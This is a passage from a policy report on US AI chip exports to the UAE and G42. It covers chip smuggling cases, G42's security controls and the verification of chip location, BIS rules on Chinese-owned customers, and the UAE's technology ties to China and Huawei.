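| Someone steals weights or know-how | Access controls, staff screening, the model developer's own security | A copy leaves nothing missing from the rack |

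### The record on smuggling

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a Center for a New American Security paper, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. The median estimate was 140,000, four times the number of GPUs that Washington approved for G42, though most of the smuggled chips would have been older models.

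Prosecutors in the United States and Singapore have brought several large cases. The figures below come from their announcement of each case. In the Texas case, the company and its owner pleaded guilty.

| Case | Scale | Reported route |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | Servers worth about $390 million | Singapore to Malaysia, final destination unclear |
| Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100 GPUs, plus attempts to send newer ones | Malaysia and Thailand |
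| Texas, December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 GPUs, sent or nearly sent | United States to China |
| New York, March 2026 | At least $510 million of servers, out of $2.5 billion sold to one buyer | South-East Asia |

None of these routes is known to have included the UAE, and nobody appears to have been publicly charged with smuggling advanced AI chips through the country. But in January 2025 an unnamed source told Reuters that organised smuggling of AI chips to China had been traced to Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. Washington has also repeatedly penalised Emirati trading firms for supplying other controlled goods to Iran and Russia. When BIS relaxed the rules in July 2026, it acknowledged the problem in the Federal Register and wrote that it works with the Emirati authorities to keep "illicit procurement networks" from exploiting the country's new status and its transport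 links.

BIS cited "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" when it extended the licence requirement to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries in November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The UAE's absence from this group is limited evidence of trust, because BIS was citing this risk to justify a new licence requirement, and unlisted buyers in the UAE already faced one.

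### What the size of a rack changes

In 2025, the Trump administration and Nvidia argued that the newest hardware is too bulky to smuggle easily. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, described racks eight feet tall that weigh two tons, and said it was simple to check on them by visiting the data centre and counting. Jensen Huang said nobody could carry off such a system unnoticed. A thief would need lifting equipment and a truck, and the buyer would need liquid cooling and about 140 kilowatts of power.

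This is a good argument against theft by outsiders, even though a rack can be taken apart. Its GPUs sit in 18 removable trays of four, but missing trays would be obvious, and a thief would have little use for them without a compatible rack.

Size offers much less protection if the owner takes part in the smuggling. In the New York case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set out dummy servers to deceive inspectors. The technology news site The Information reported in December 2025 that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had used smuggled Blackwell chips. The chips had reportedly passed inspection in data centres outside China before smugglers dismantled the servers and took them into the country. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom" data centres. If the report is right, a single successful inspection is weak evidence that the chips will stay where they are.

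G42 could lose the millions of GPUs planned for the campus if such a scheme were discovered, while even its whole allowance of 35,000 GPUs would add only modestly to China's supply. A dishonest employee or contractor might be more willing to take the risk, but could hardly remove hundreds of racks without help from management.

Someone still has to count the chips. BIS says it has "an Export Control Officer presence" in the UAE but does not say how many officers are there. The agency had only about a dozen such officers worldwide in 2025, and whoever is posted to the UAE must also watch for aircraft parts, drones and other sensitive goods. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, points out that BIS laid off staff and lost $20 million of its budget in 2025. The head of the agency has said enforcement is understaffed, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National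 Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026), published five days after G42 received its licensing exemption.

The shortage should not prevent a check of the first batch, because G42's full allowance would fill only about 486 racks, which one inspector could count in a day or two. The shortage matters more for the finished campus, which could hold 36,000 racks, and for slower work such as tracing who owns each customer.

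### The Regulated Technology Environment

G42 keeps its American chips inside the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), which it developed under the guidance of both governments. The company has cited these controls to argue that it should be allowed to own the chips, not just host them for others. In October 2025, after Washington reportedly left G42 out of the first licences, a spokesperson said the company had the protocols to "safely house — and own" the chips, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

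G42 has published only a short description of the RTE, which names the types of control but does not say how strict they are.

**Physical access controls** determine who can enter the building and touch the machines. They are the main defence against removing a rack, and they make it harder to attach a device that copies data.

**Logical access controls** limit who can use accounts and networks. A technician who replaces a cooling pump does not need to log in to the models, and a customer who rents two racks should not be able to access any others.

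**Personnel screening** covers the people who receive this access. It is especially important in the UAE, where foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population. The Atlantic Council listed dependence on foreign staff as a weakness, and background checks are harder when an applicant's records are spread over several countries.

Monitoring and logging continuously record what people do on the system. The records help investigators after an incident, and can help stop one if somebody reviews them quickly enough.

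**Segregation** keeps the regulated chips apart from other equipment and users. G42's removal of Huawei equipment served a similar purpose, since the US government did not want American chips connected to hardware it distrusts.

Customer screening is the most important control on remote access, but G42 lists screening only for personnel. Its "strict authorization protocols" may cover customers too. For customer screening to be adequate, G42 would have to establish who ultimately owns each customer and where that owner is based, and check again whenever the ownership changed. Otherwise a company could pass as Emirati or Singaporean while doing all its work for a parent in China.

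#### What the American standard adds

G42 says the RTE's controls align with the "principles" of NIST SP 800-53. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes this catalogue of security controls, which American federal agencies must use for most of their computer systems. It groups the controls into 20 families, including access control, staff security, physical protection and supply chains. Agencies choose a low, moderate or high baseline depending on how much harm a failure could cause, then adapt it to the system.

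The catalogue is detailed and demanding, so using it is a good sign. But alignment with its principles is a looser claim than compliance with a named baseline, and G42 has not said which baseline it follows or which controls it has left out. NIST wrote the catalogue mainly to keep unauthorised people out of a system. A Chinese-owned customer with a valid contract and password would be authorised unless G42's own rules excluded it.

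#### Oversight and audits

The best public evidence that the RTE is actually in place comes from the US State Department. After officials from both countries met in Washington on 26 March 2026, the department described the RTE as "already operational" and said that both sides regarded it as a "gold-standard framework". UAE Preferred published the full statement, and Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes the same passage from a department email. G42 had also said, in a press release on its chip approval, that the framework was approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines.

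The State Department wanted the partnership to succeed, though, and its statement describes no test of the controls. The department also praised G42's efforts to "enhance" the environment to meet jointly agreed requirements, which suggests that some work remained.

In May 2025, Combs reported in *UAE ambassador promotes technology security of AI acceleration plans with US* that Al Otaiba had promised regular audits, "third-party validations" and active oversight by both governments. As of early December 2026, neither the governments nor G42 appears to have published an independent audit or named an auditor, though American officials may have received confidential audits. There is good reason to keep most of an audit secret, since the full text would be useful to attackers, but that reason does not apply to the auditor's name or a one-page summary.

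Visits by policy analysts can inform the debate, but they are no substitute for inspections. *Notes from the UAE* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025), written by a supporter of chip controls on China, is based on a December 2025 tour of the country that the UAE embassy sponsored. Guests of the embassy are in no position to check serial numbers, and the tour took place before the ambassador announced any delivery.

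The first batch probably has stronger legal protection than later ones, because it would have come under the security conditions of G42's November 2025 licence. The July 2026 rule does not mention the RTE. The American Security Project has called on BIS to clarify what it requires of Gulf companies. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that it is unclear what the United States got in return for the July concessions.

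### The common operating picture

On 23 February 2026, G42 announced that it intended to build a "common operating picture" on top of the RTE. This is a military term for a single display that shows several commanders the same situation. G42's version would show US officials where the company's American chips are, who controls them and whether the people using them are authorised.

This would fill an important gap. Even a perfect count of the racks would not show who is using them, and American officials may learn little from the RTE's logs if only G42 can read them.

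#### How it could work

G42 has promised to verify the location of its hardware and to track its use with cryptography, down to individual tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). It has not explained how, but the basic techniques are familiar.

A chip can contain a secret key that its owner cannot read or copy. An inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with the key. The signature, which a dummy server could not produce, shows that this particular chip is switched on and responding.

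The time the reply takes can also show how far away the chip could be. The nearest part of China is roughly 2,400 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, so a signal through optical fibre would take at least 24 milliseconds to get there and back. If the reply arrives in two milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software to help customers check the location of their chips, starting with Blackwell.

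To track use, the operator could give each approved customer a digital credential and have the system sign a record of every job. If each record contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, nobody can delete or alter an entry without detection. Officials could then compare the total computing time recorded with what the chips could have delivered, and investigate if a large amount is unexplained.

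These methods still rely on correct information about people. Cryptography can prove that a job came from the holder of a particular credential, but not whether the holder is working for a Chinese company. Officials also can't tell whether a chip that stops responding to location checks is broken, switched off or being shipped elsewhere.

#### Who would see the data

Jacob Helberg of the State Department told a House committee the day after the announcement that the system could give "American policymakers" total transparency about access to G42's clusters, Combs reported. The UAE Embassy promises visibility to "US partners", which could also mean companies such as Microsoft or Nvidia. G42 offers only "structured engagement channels" with the relevant authorities.

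The three descriptions leave it unclear whether BIS would, for example, have a live connection to the system and be able to query any chip, or receive a monthly summary from G42. A live connection would make it much harder for G42 to leave something out. It is also unclear whether officials could see what customers ask the models as well as who the customers are. Foreign governments and businesses might hesitate to use a data centre where US officials could read their prompts.

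The system also has a narrow scope. Helberg spoke of clusters that G42 uses and owns. Nobody has announced that it will cover Microsoft's GPUs in the country, or the chips that Emirati government agencies can now import without a licence. The system is voluntary, and the July rule does not make G42's exemption depend on it. Washington could still require it when the exemption comes up for renewal in April 2027.

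#### What was running by late 2026

Official accounts of the system's progress do not agree. In its press release on the chip approval, G42 said the licensing built on "a common operating picture developed through close U.S.–UAE collaboration", apparently using "common operating picture" to mean a shared understanding. In February 2026, G42 said it planned to develop the monitoring system. A month later, the State Department said that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" it.

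By the summer, the UAE was describing the framework as already operating. Almheiri (2026), the country's commercial attaché in Washington, wrote on 1 July in *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* that it "gives US partners continuous, verifiable visibility" over American chips in the UAE. But the embassy's web page, which dates from July or later, says only that G42 "is piloting" the system.

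The embassy's more modest wording is probably accurate. A pilot would fit the speed of the work and the small number of chips that had arrived. Almheiri may have been describing what the system is designed to do. Neither G42 nor the US government appears to have announced a full launch since. By early December, the system might have covered every chip in the first batch or just a few test racks.

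Talal Al Kaissi, who runs Core42, has spoken of the need for a "verified and viable trusted control regime", according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership*. On the public evidence, G42 has working controls, but the system for verifying them is still being developed.

### The rules on Chinese-owned users

For most of the period since 2022, a Chinese company could use advanced chips without smuggling them. BIS concluded in a 2009 opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data centre in Abu Dhabi could therefore import a GPU under licence and, unless the licence prohibited it, lawfully rent remote access to it to a company in Beijing.

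BIS issued guidance in May 2026 on Chinese-owned companies that receive chips outside China, and in November it wrote a separate rule on those that rent them.

#### The guidance of 31 May 2026

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, wherever the company is located. Exporters therefore need a licence to supply a Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary, just as they do to supply the firm in China.

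The AI Diffusion Rule moved part of this requirement to another section of the regulations in January 2025. When the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, some companies seem to have concluded that the requirement no longer applied either. On 31 May 2026, BIS told them that the requirement had never lapsed. Exporters must check a customer's ownership as well as its location, according to a legal summary on Mondaq that gives the UAE as an example of a customer's location.

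The misunderstanding may have let many chips reach Chinese companies. A source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands had gone to those companies' overseas units in the meantime, according to Quartz (2026). That is one unnamed person's estimate, but even the lower end would be several times G42's allowance.

BIS also let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using chips they already had, until further notice. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the guidance does not define the term or specify how long the reprieve will last.

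The gap was probably much smaller in the UAE than in Malaysia, and for the UAE the guidance mostly repeated an existing requirement. Until July 2026, the UAE was in one of the country groups for which BIS was still enforcing the licence requirement, so exporters needed a licence to ship chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai, whatever they believed about parent companies. They still need one because such a subsidiary is not on the list of approved recipients.

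#### The rule of 19 November 2026

The November rule matters much more for the UAE, because the licence requirement had not covered renting. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could also help the department answer its critics.

BIS does not treat a data centre's service as an export, but the rule lets it regulate that service by restricting the supply of chips to the data centre. The limit of 12 million TPP for Chinese-owned customers very probably applies to the UAE's approved recipients too.

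If a Shanghai company asked Core42 for GB300 capacity in Abu Dhabi, Core42 could rent it two racks without a licence, provided it had no other such customers. Two racks contain 144 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Nvidia rates each GPU at about 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 60,000, so two racks provide about 8.6 million TPP. A third rack would bring the total to about 13 million, above the limit.

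The rule can also apply to chips already in the UAE. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies when a chip is exported for a permitted purpose but later used to serve such customers above the threshold, even if the current holder took no part in the original sale. G42 could not avoid the rule by importing the racks for Emirati customers and offering them to the Shanghai company a year later.

Two racks are still useful to a Chinese developer. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At roughly the same speed, the 760 or so H100s that equal the threshold would finish that run in five months. The leading models of late 2026 need far more computing power, so the rule would prevent a Chinese company from training one in the UAE but would still allow research and smaller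 products.

It is not entirely clear how BIS will count computing power towards the limit. Wiley describes the limit as applying to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If each customer had a separate allowance, one data centre could serve many Chinese firms without a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could change the threshold. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so past customers may end up in dispute with BIS.

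No public figures appear to show how much computing power Chinese companies were renting in the UAE before the rule. Licence applications from data centres that were already above the limit could give BIS its first good estimate. Stan reports that if a government tolerates evasion, Washington could restrict imports or put companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. The UAE has more to lose from such measures than most countries, but the threat is only useful if BIS can identify the customers. The common operating picture would help BIS do so if G42 completes it and gives officials direct access.

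### Stolen models and know-how

Stealing a model can be much easier than stealing the hardware. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Copying it also removes nothing from the data center, so counting the racks would not reveal the theft.

The relevant safeguards are the RTE's access controls, its staff screening and whatever the model's developer adds. Limiting how much data can leave the machines is useful because the answers a model sends to users are tiny compared with its weights. The common operating picture would probably help less, because it is meant to show which customers used the chips, and an administrator who copies a file may not look like a customer.

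Export law no longer includes a specific control on the weights of advanced AI models. The AI Diffusion Rule created one for the most advanced closed models, but the administration never enforced it, and the November rule removed it, according to Morrison Foerster. A developer such as OpenAI now has to decide largely for itself which models are safe to keep in Abu Dhabi.

The risk of theft depends on which models run on the chips. Nobody needs to steal a model that is free to download, but a Chinese competitor would very much like to have OpenAI's newest one. The partners had not announced the opening of Stargate UAE by early December 2026, so this risk was probably still small for G42's first batch. Microsoft, however, already offers leading closed models from its own data centres in the UAE.

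Know-how is harder to contain, because an engineer who has learned to run a large GB300 cluster can take a job elsewhere. But Chinese companies already employ many people who can run large clusters, so they would gain much less from hiring one more than from getting the weights of a leading model.

### How to confirm where the first batch is

An outside observer would first need to know how many chips there are and who received them. Nvidia and the companies that assemble its racks keep serial numbers, so they could give an auditor a complete list of what they sent.

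The auditor would then compare the list with the machines in Abu Dhabi and have each GPU sign a random number, to rule out dummies. The auditor would have to be independent of G42 and return without warning, since the racks could be moved after a single visit. Electricity records would provide a cross-check. A batch of 5,000 working GPUs should draw just under 10 megawatts, and a sudden drop would need an explanation.

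To rule out remote use by Chinese companies, the auditor would also need a list of customers, including who ultimately owns each customer and how much computing time it used. The total time used should roughly match what the chips could have supplied. G42 could reasonably keep the names confidential as long as BIS could see them.

The public would need only a short statement with the auditor's name, the date, the number of chips shipped, the number found and the share of computing time that went to Chinese-owned users. Neither government has published any of these figures.

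## Whether the UAE is committed to American technology alone

Ambassador Al Otaiba's pledge in a May 2026 speech, "We are not hedging", is well supported for the hardware that runs large AI models, which the UAE buys from American companies. No Emirati company appears to have ordered Chinese AI chips in quantity. But the pledge is not true of technology in general, because both of the country's phone operators took on new projects with Huawei in the five months before the speech, and one of Abu Dhabi's best-known AI models was built on a Chinese one.

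### What would count as hedging

Al Otaiba followed the pledge with "We are not diversifying away" and "We made a choice". He was talking about AI infrastructure, so the fairest reading is that the UAE will build its large AI systems on American hardware and will not keep a Chinese supplier in reserve. Taken literally, though, "All in on American tech" would also cover phone networks, cloud services and AI models. He did not promise in the speech that the UAE would side with the United States against China in foreign policy.

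Buying from a Chinese company can reasonably be counted as hedging when it would help the UAE carry on if Washington cut off its access to American technology. A stockpile of Huawei AI chips would clearly help and a shipment of furniture would not, but most real cases fall somewhere in between.

| Area | What would count as hedging | Record up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Large orders from Huawei or another Chinese maker | None publicly known |
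| Investment | Keeping stakes in Chinese technology companies | G42 gave up its China fund in 2024, but a sister company took it over |
| AI models | Building products on Chinese models | At least one prominent case, in September 2025 |
| Phone networks and cloud | New projects with Chinese suppliers | Several between October 2025 and April 2026 |
| Defence and finance | Weapons or payment systems that could replace American ones | Some ties, alongside a much closer military partnership with Washington |

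The UAE has also made a more formal commitment than the ambassador's. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the country had agreed to "cut AI ties with China" in return for Nvidia chips and other advanced American technology. Neither government appears to have published the agreement's wording, so it is unclear whether "AI ties" covers Chinese models, research partnerships and investments, or only hardware.

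### G42's break with China

G42 was close to Chinese companies from the start. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had made a deal with Huawei shortly before G42 began, while running another Emirati technology firm, according to The Washington Institute, an American think tank. G42 later built infrastructure with Huawei, worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI and bought shares in ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

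In November 2023 the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies were worried about these links. In December, Fortune (2023) reported that Xiao had responded by telling the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides," and that G42 had promised to switch from Chinese hardware suppliers to American ones. The House Select Committee on China still asked the Commerce Department in January 2024 to consider trade restrictions on G42. The company "categorically" denied the committee's allegations about links to the Chinese government and its military industry, according to AFP's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024).

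Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 moved computing work to Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. The two companies also signed what the UAE Embassy calls an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, with binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, welcomed the deal in June 2024 because it offered an alternative to Huawei, according to Lim (2024), *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*. G42 gave a commercial reason for its change of direction, saying that it wanted to work with the most sophisticated AI companies and that those were American.

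Accounts differ on whether the Huawei equipment had been removed by the time Microsoft invested. TNW describes the removal as complete, while *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, mentions only a promise to remove it. The equipment has probably been removed by now. The Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security FOR SALE* (2026), one of the harshest criticisms of G42, accused the company of having built its infrastructure with Huawei but did not allege that Huawei equipment was still in use.

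#### The Chinese investments

G42's sale of its Chinese holdings was a less complete break with China, because the stakes stayed within the group of companies that its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, controls. G42 had owned them through a fund called 42XFund, whose stakes included units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. In July 2024 Bloomberg (2024) reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over management of the fund. Lunate belonged to International Holding Company, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. His private Royal Group was the majority owner of that company and the parent of G42.

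Lunate declined to comment, and the Emirati government did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. The Senate Democrats treat the transfer as an attempt to hide G42's links to Beijing, which may be too strong, since the terms of G42's understanding with the Biden administration were secret and may have covered only G42. A small stake in ByteDance also would not replace American chips. But the transfer shows that a promise by G42 doesn't bind the rest of Sheikh Tahnoon's businesses, which matters because they include MGX and several other Emirati technology investors.

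Some of G42's links to Chinese companies may also have outlasted the Microsoft deal. *The UAE's G42 Group* (Guzansky and Lavi, 2024), a November 2024 paper for the Israeli think tank INSS, said that G42 still had connections with BGI, the drug maker Sinopharm and the technology company Tencent. G42 had worked with BGI on Covid tests and with Sinopharm on vaccine trials in 2020, so those two ties may have been more about medicine than AI.

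#### The missile report

The most serious allegation is that, before the break, G42 supplied technology to Huawei that later helped China's military extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that American intelligence agencies had learned this in 2022. The technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. The Financial Times's sources did not establish whether G42 knew how the Chinese military would use the technology, and the transfer may not have broken any law.

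FDD called the report unconfirmed but still urged Washington to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. Less than four weeks later, the Commerce Department approved G42's 35,000 GB300s. The allegation is a good reason to verify G42's assurances, but it is little evidence of how the company has behaved since 2024. American officials already had the intelligence when the Biden administration supported the Microsoft deal.

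Jacob Helberg of the State Department told a House committee in February 2026 that, "to the best of his knowledge" and after thorough due diligence, G42 had severed its Chinese ties, in TNW's paraphrase. This was a careful answer from an official who supported the sales. His claim is probably right about hardware, which Microsoft and the American government could both check, but it is less certain about everything else.

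### The talks on American ownership

In July 2026 BIS gave G42 a reason to move even closer to the United States by publishing a rule that requires the company to reapply for its licence-free status if it has not become a US company by April 2027. The next day, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors.

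By September, G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority of the company to American owners, according to a Bloomberg report cited by TNW. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. A G42 representative said the firm was focused on its long-term growth strategy and did not comment on confidential discussions. TNW noted that this was not a denial. Neither G42 nor a buyer appears to have announced a deal by early December, four months before the deadline.

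Two American companies, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, already own shares in G42. Selling a majority stake to American owners would be the best evidence yet for the pledge, because they could refuse to buy from Huawei even if the Emirati government later wanted them to. It would also be an extraordinary step for a company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon, the country's national security adviser. Creating a new American company to hold the chips might change much less, because G42 could technically comply with the rule while Sheikh Tahnoon kept control of the parent company.

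G42 is considering a sale because it wants to keep buying American chips without a licence, so the talks are better evidence of how much it values the chips than of loyalty to Washington. This motive hardly matters for the narrow pledge, since a buyer willing to give up control of its company to get American hardware is not planning to use something else.

G42 is also expanding inside the United States. Two days before the ambassador's speech, Bloomberg Law's *UAE's AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026) reported that Core42 had taken 20 megawatts of capacity in Minneapolis. That would be enough power for about 10,000 GB300 GPUs, all of which would be under the jurisdiction of American courts.

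### Buying from Nvidia's American rivals

G42 has tried not to depend on Nvidia alone. In September 2025, while still waiting for its export licence, it was looking to AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm for some of the campus's computing power, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025). G42 also owns part of Cerebras. The US government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks cleared that stake in March 2025.

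This is diversification, but not the kind the ambassador ruled out. Having several suppliers protects G42 if Nvidia raises its prices or runs short of chips, but not if Washington restricts exports, because all four companies are American and BIS controls the exports of their advanced AI chips. The arrangement may even spread American hardware further. Ghosh (2026) reported in June, in *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants*, that G42 had signed an agreement to deploy a supercomputer in India that runs on Cerebras technology.

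### Chinese and Emirati models

The choice of AI models is less one-sided. Alibaba and other Chinese companies release many models with open weights, so anyone can download and adapt them. In September 2025, G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model. Its developers took Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, trained it further on mathematics, coding and science problems, and ran the result on Cerebras hardware.

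Chinese weights serve as a hedge in one respect, because Washington cannot take back a file that an Emirati developer has already downloaded. But the developer still needs chips to run it. Using Qwen is also weak evidence of political allegiance, since American companies use it too. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied on it heavily. K2 Think most likely uses Qwen because Qwen was the best free starting point of its size.

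The Emirati developers have since moved towards their own models. In January 2026 the university released a successor to K2 Think based on a model it had trained from scratch. According to Hussain, one of the two main parts of the UAE's AI strategy is to develop language models and export them to countries that Western products serve poorly. These models would run on American chips but compete with American models such as those behind ChatGPT.

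G42 continued to express interest in open models after the pledge. In July 2026 it joined an alliance started by Nvidia (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*), and Xiao called the most advanced open models "essential". Good American open models would reduce the need for Qwen, but the UAE does not intend to rely only on closed models that an American company can switch off.

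### Huawei in the phone networks

Telecoms provide the clearest evidence against a broad reading of the pledge. A federal investment fund owns a majority of each of the UAE's two phone operators, e& and du. Both work with Huawei on 5G-Advanced, the newest version of 5G.

On 17 December 2025 du and Huawei announced a three-year agreement after building a microwave link that carries 25 gigabits a second between a phone mast and the rest of the network. Such links replace optical fibre where laying cable is difficult. Huawei's *du first global integration of 25Gbps E-band Backhaul into 5G-A* (2025) describes the deal as a framework for developing technology together, "not just a procurement arrangement".

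du and Huawei signed another memorandum in March 2026, less than two months before the ambassador's speech. It covers the network from its radio equipment to its core, which identifies users and directs their traffic, according to Al Bawaba's *du and Huawei partner to deliver 10gbps network experience through 5G-A technology* (2026). It also includes using AI to run the network. A memorandum is usually a statement of intent, so du may buy less than the announcement suggests.

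In April, e& completed a trial with Huawei of "network slicing", which divides one physical network into several virtual ones and gives each the capacity it needs. Mid-East.Info's *e& and Huawei redefine 5G-Advanced with intelligent dynamic network slicing* (2026) says that e& plans to add AI that predicts demand. The technology chiefs of both operators gave speed, reliability and better service as the reasons for the projects, and neither mentioned the United States.

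These projects keep engineers and sales staff from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, in the UAE working with state-controlled customers. The projects don't give the UAE a substitute for Nvidia's chips, but if it ever wanted Huawei's AI chips, it would already have a relationship with the company.

The UAE has also kept Huawei even though doing so complicated its purchase of American F-35 fighter jets. It suspended talks on the jets in December 2021, partly because Washington wanted assurances about Huawei's role in the country's 5G network. An Emirati official cited cost, technical requirements and "sovereign operational restrictions".

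Chinese companies operate in other parts of the UAE's digital economy, and the country evidently sees no need to choose between American and Chinese technology in every market. Alibaba opened its second Dubai data centre in October 2025. The following month, the Chinese company WeRide began charging for rides in driverless cars in Abu Dhabi through the American app Uber. WeRide's newest cars use Nvidia chips.

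### Military and economic ties

The UAE's relations with China's armed forces contradict the broadest reading of the pledge. In 2021 the Biden administration pressed the UAE to stop work at a Chinese-run port near Abu Dhabi that American officials suspected had a military purpose. In December of that year, Anwar Gargash, an adviser to the Emirati president, said work had stopped but that the UAE did not consider the facility military. Leaked American intelligence suggested in 2023 that construction had continued, according to Middle East Eye. The Emirati and Chinese air forces held joint exercises in western China in August 2023 and July 2024.

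Chinese customs figures put trade between China and the UAE at about $102 billion in 2024, roughly three times American goods trade with the UAE. This trade is not hedging by itself, since the United States trades far more with China than the UAE does. A better example of hedging is mBridge, a payment system that the Emirati central bank has developed with those of China, Hong Kong and Thailand. It could let banks settle payments without dollars, which would be useful to a country that feared American sanctions.

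The UAE's security relationship with Washington is still far deeper than the one with Beijing, and the Iran war seems to have strengthened ties with Washington. The UAE hosts American troops, and BIS cited the country's help during Operation Epic Fury when it relaxed the export rules. In July 2026 the UAE and US Central Command set up Task Force Talon Synapse, a joint team in Abu Dhabi that develops military uses of AI, according to the UAE Embassy. The Pentagon would be very unlikely to share such work with a partner that it expected to pass the results to Beijing, though Pentagon officials doubted in 2024 that G42 would fully separate from China.

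### Pax Silica, OPEC and sovereign decisions

Al Otaiba presented two diplomatic moves as part of the same choice. The UAE signed the Pax Silica declaration on 14 January 2026 and has been active in the coalition since. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, became a founding member of the coalition's investor group, and a minister promised "unwavering commitment" at the coalition's second summit in June, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026). The Emirati delegation included the telecoms regulator, which oversees the two operators that work with Huawei.

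Membership is good evidence that the UAE wants a place in American supply chains, but weak evidence that it has given up Chinese ones. South Korea and Singapore are also members, and China is the largest trading partner of both.

Leaving OPEC is even less relevant to the pledge. The ambassador described it as a move from a club "built for oil-dependent states" to one built on AI and advanced technology. The departure does show that the government will abandon an alignment of nearly 60 years when its interests change. But it also lets the UAE sell more oil, and China is one of its biggest customers.

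The US-UAE working group on AI met for the first time in Washington on 26 March 2026. The State Department reported that Emirati officials wanted to move closer to American technology and standards "while preserving the UAE's sovereign decision-making", according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'*. In other words, the UAE will use American technology and follow American rules for it, but Washington doesn't get a veto over its other decisions.

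The UAE has previously accepted strict American conditions without promising to buy only American products. In a 2009 agreement with the United States on civilian nuclear energy, it gave up the right to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, the two activities that can produce material for a bomb. It then bought its reactors from South Korea.

### How long the choice might last

The record supports the narrow version of the pledge, and self-interest is the main reason to believe it. Nvidia's chips are much better than Huawei's, Huawei has few to spare, and G42 would put its whole campus at risk by using both. In October 2026, Al Otaiba still called the partnership "stronger and more determined than ever" (Combs, 2026, *UAE is powering along with US technology co-operation, Yousef Al Otaiba says*).

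The UAE's choice of supplier rests on self-interest, so it could change, as G42's did in 2023. The UAE would have more reason to look elsewhere if BIS let G42's exemption lapse in April 2027 and then delayed its licences, particularly if Huawei had by then begun to export good chips in volume. An American majority owner would make it much harder for G42 to return to Chinese hardware, but not for other Emirati firms. In telecoms, du's three-year agreement with Huawei should run until about the end of 2028, and its renewal would suggest that "all in" still refers only to AI.

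## Whether the data centres can be protected from Iran

The UAE can limit how much an Iranian attack would destroy, but it can't rule out a successful one while the war continues. In March 2026 drones hit two Amazon data centres in the country, even though Emirati air defences were shooting down more than 90% of the drones they detected. A single strike could destroy the chips that Ambassador Al Otaiba announced in May, because one building could hold all 35,000 GPUs that Washington had approved for G42.

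### The Amazon attacks

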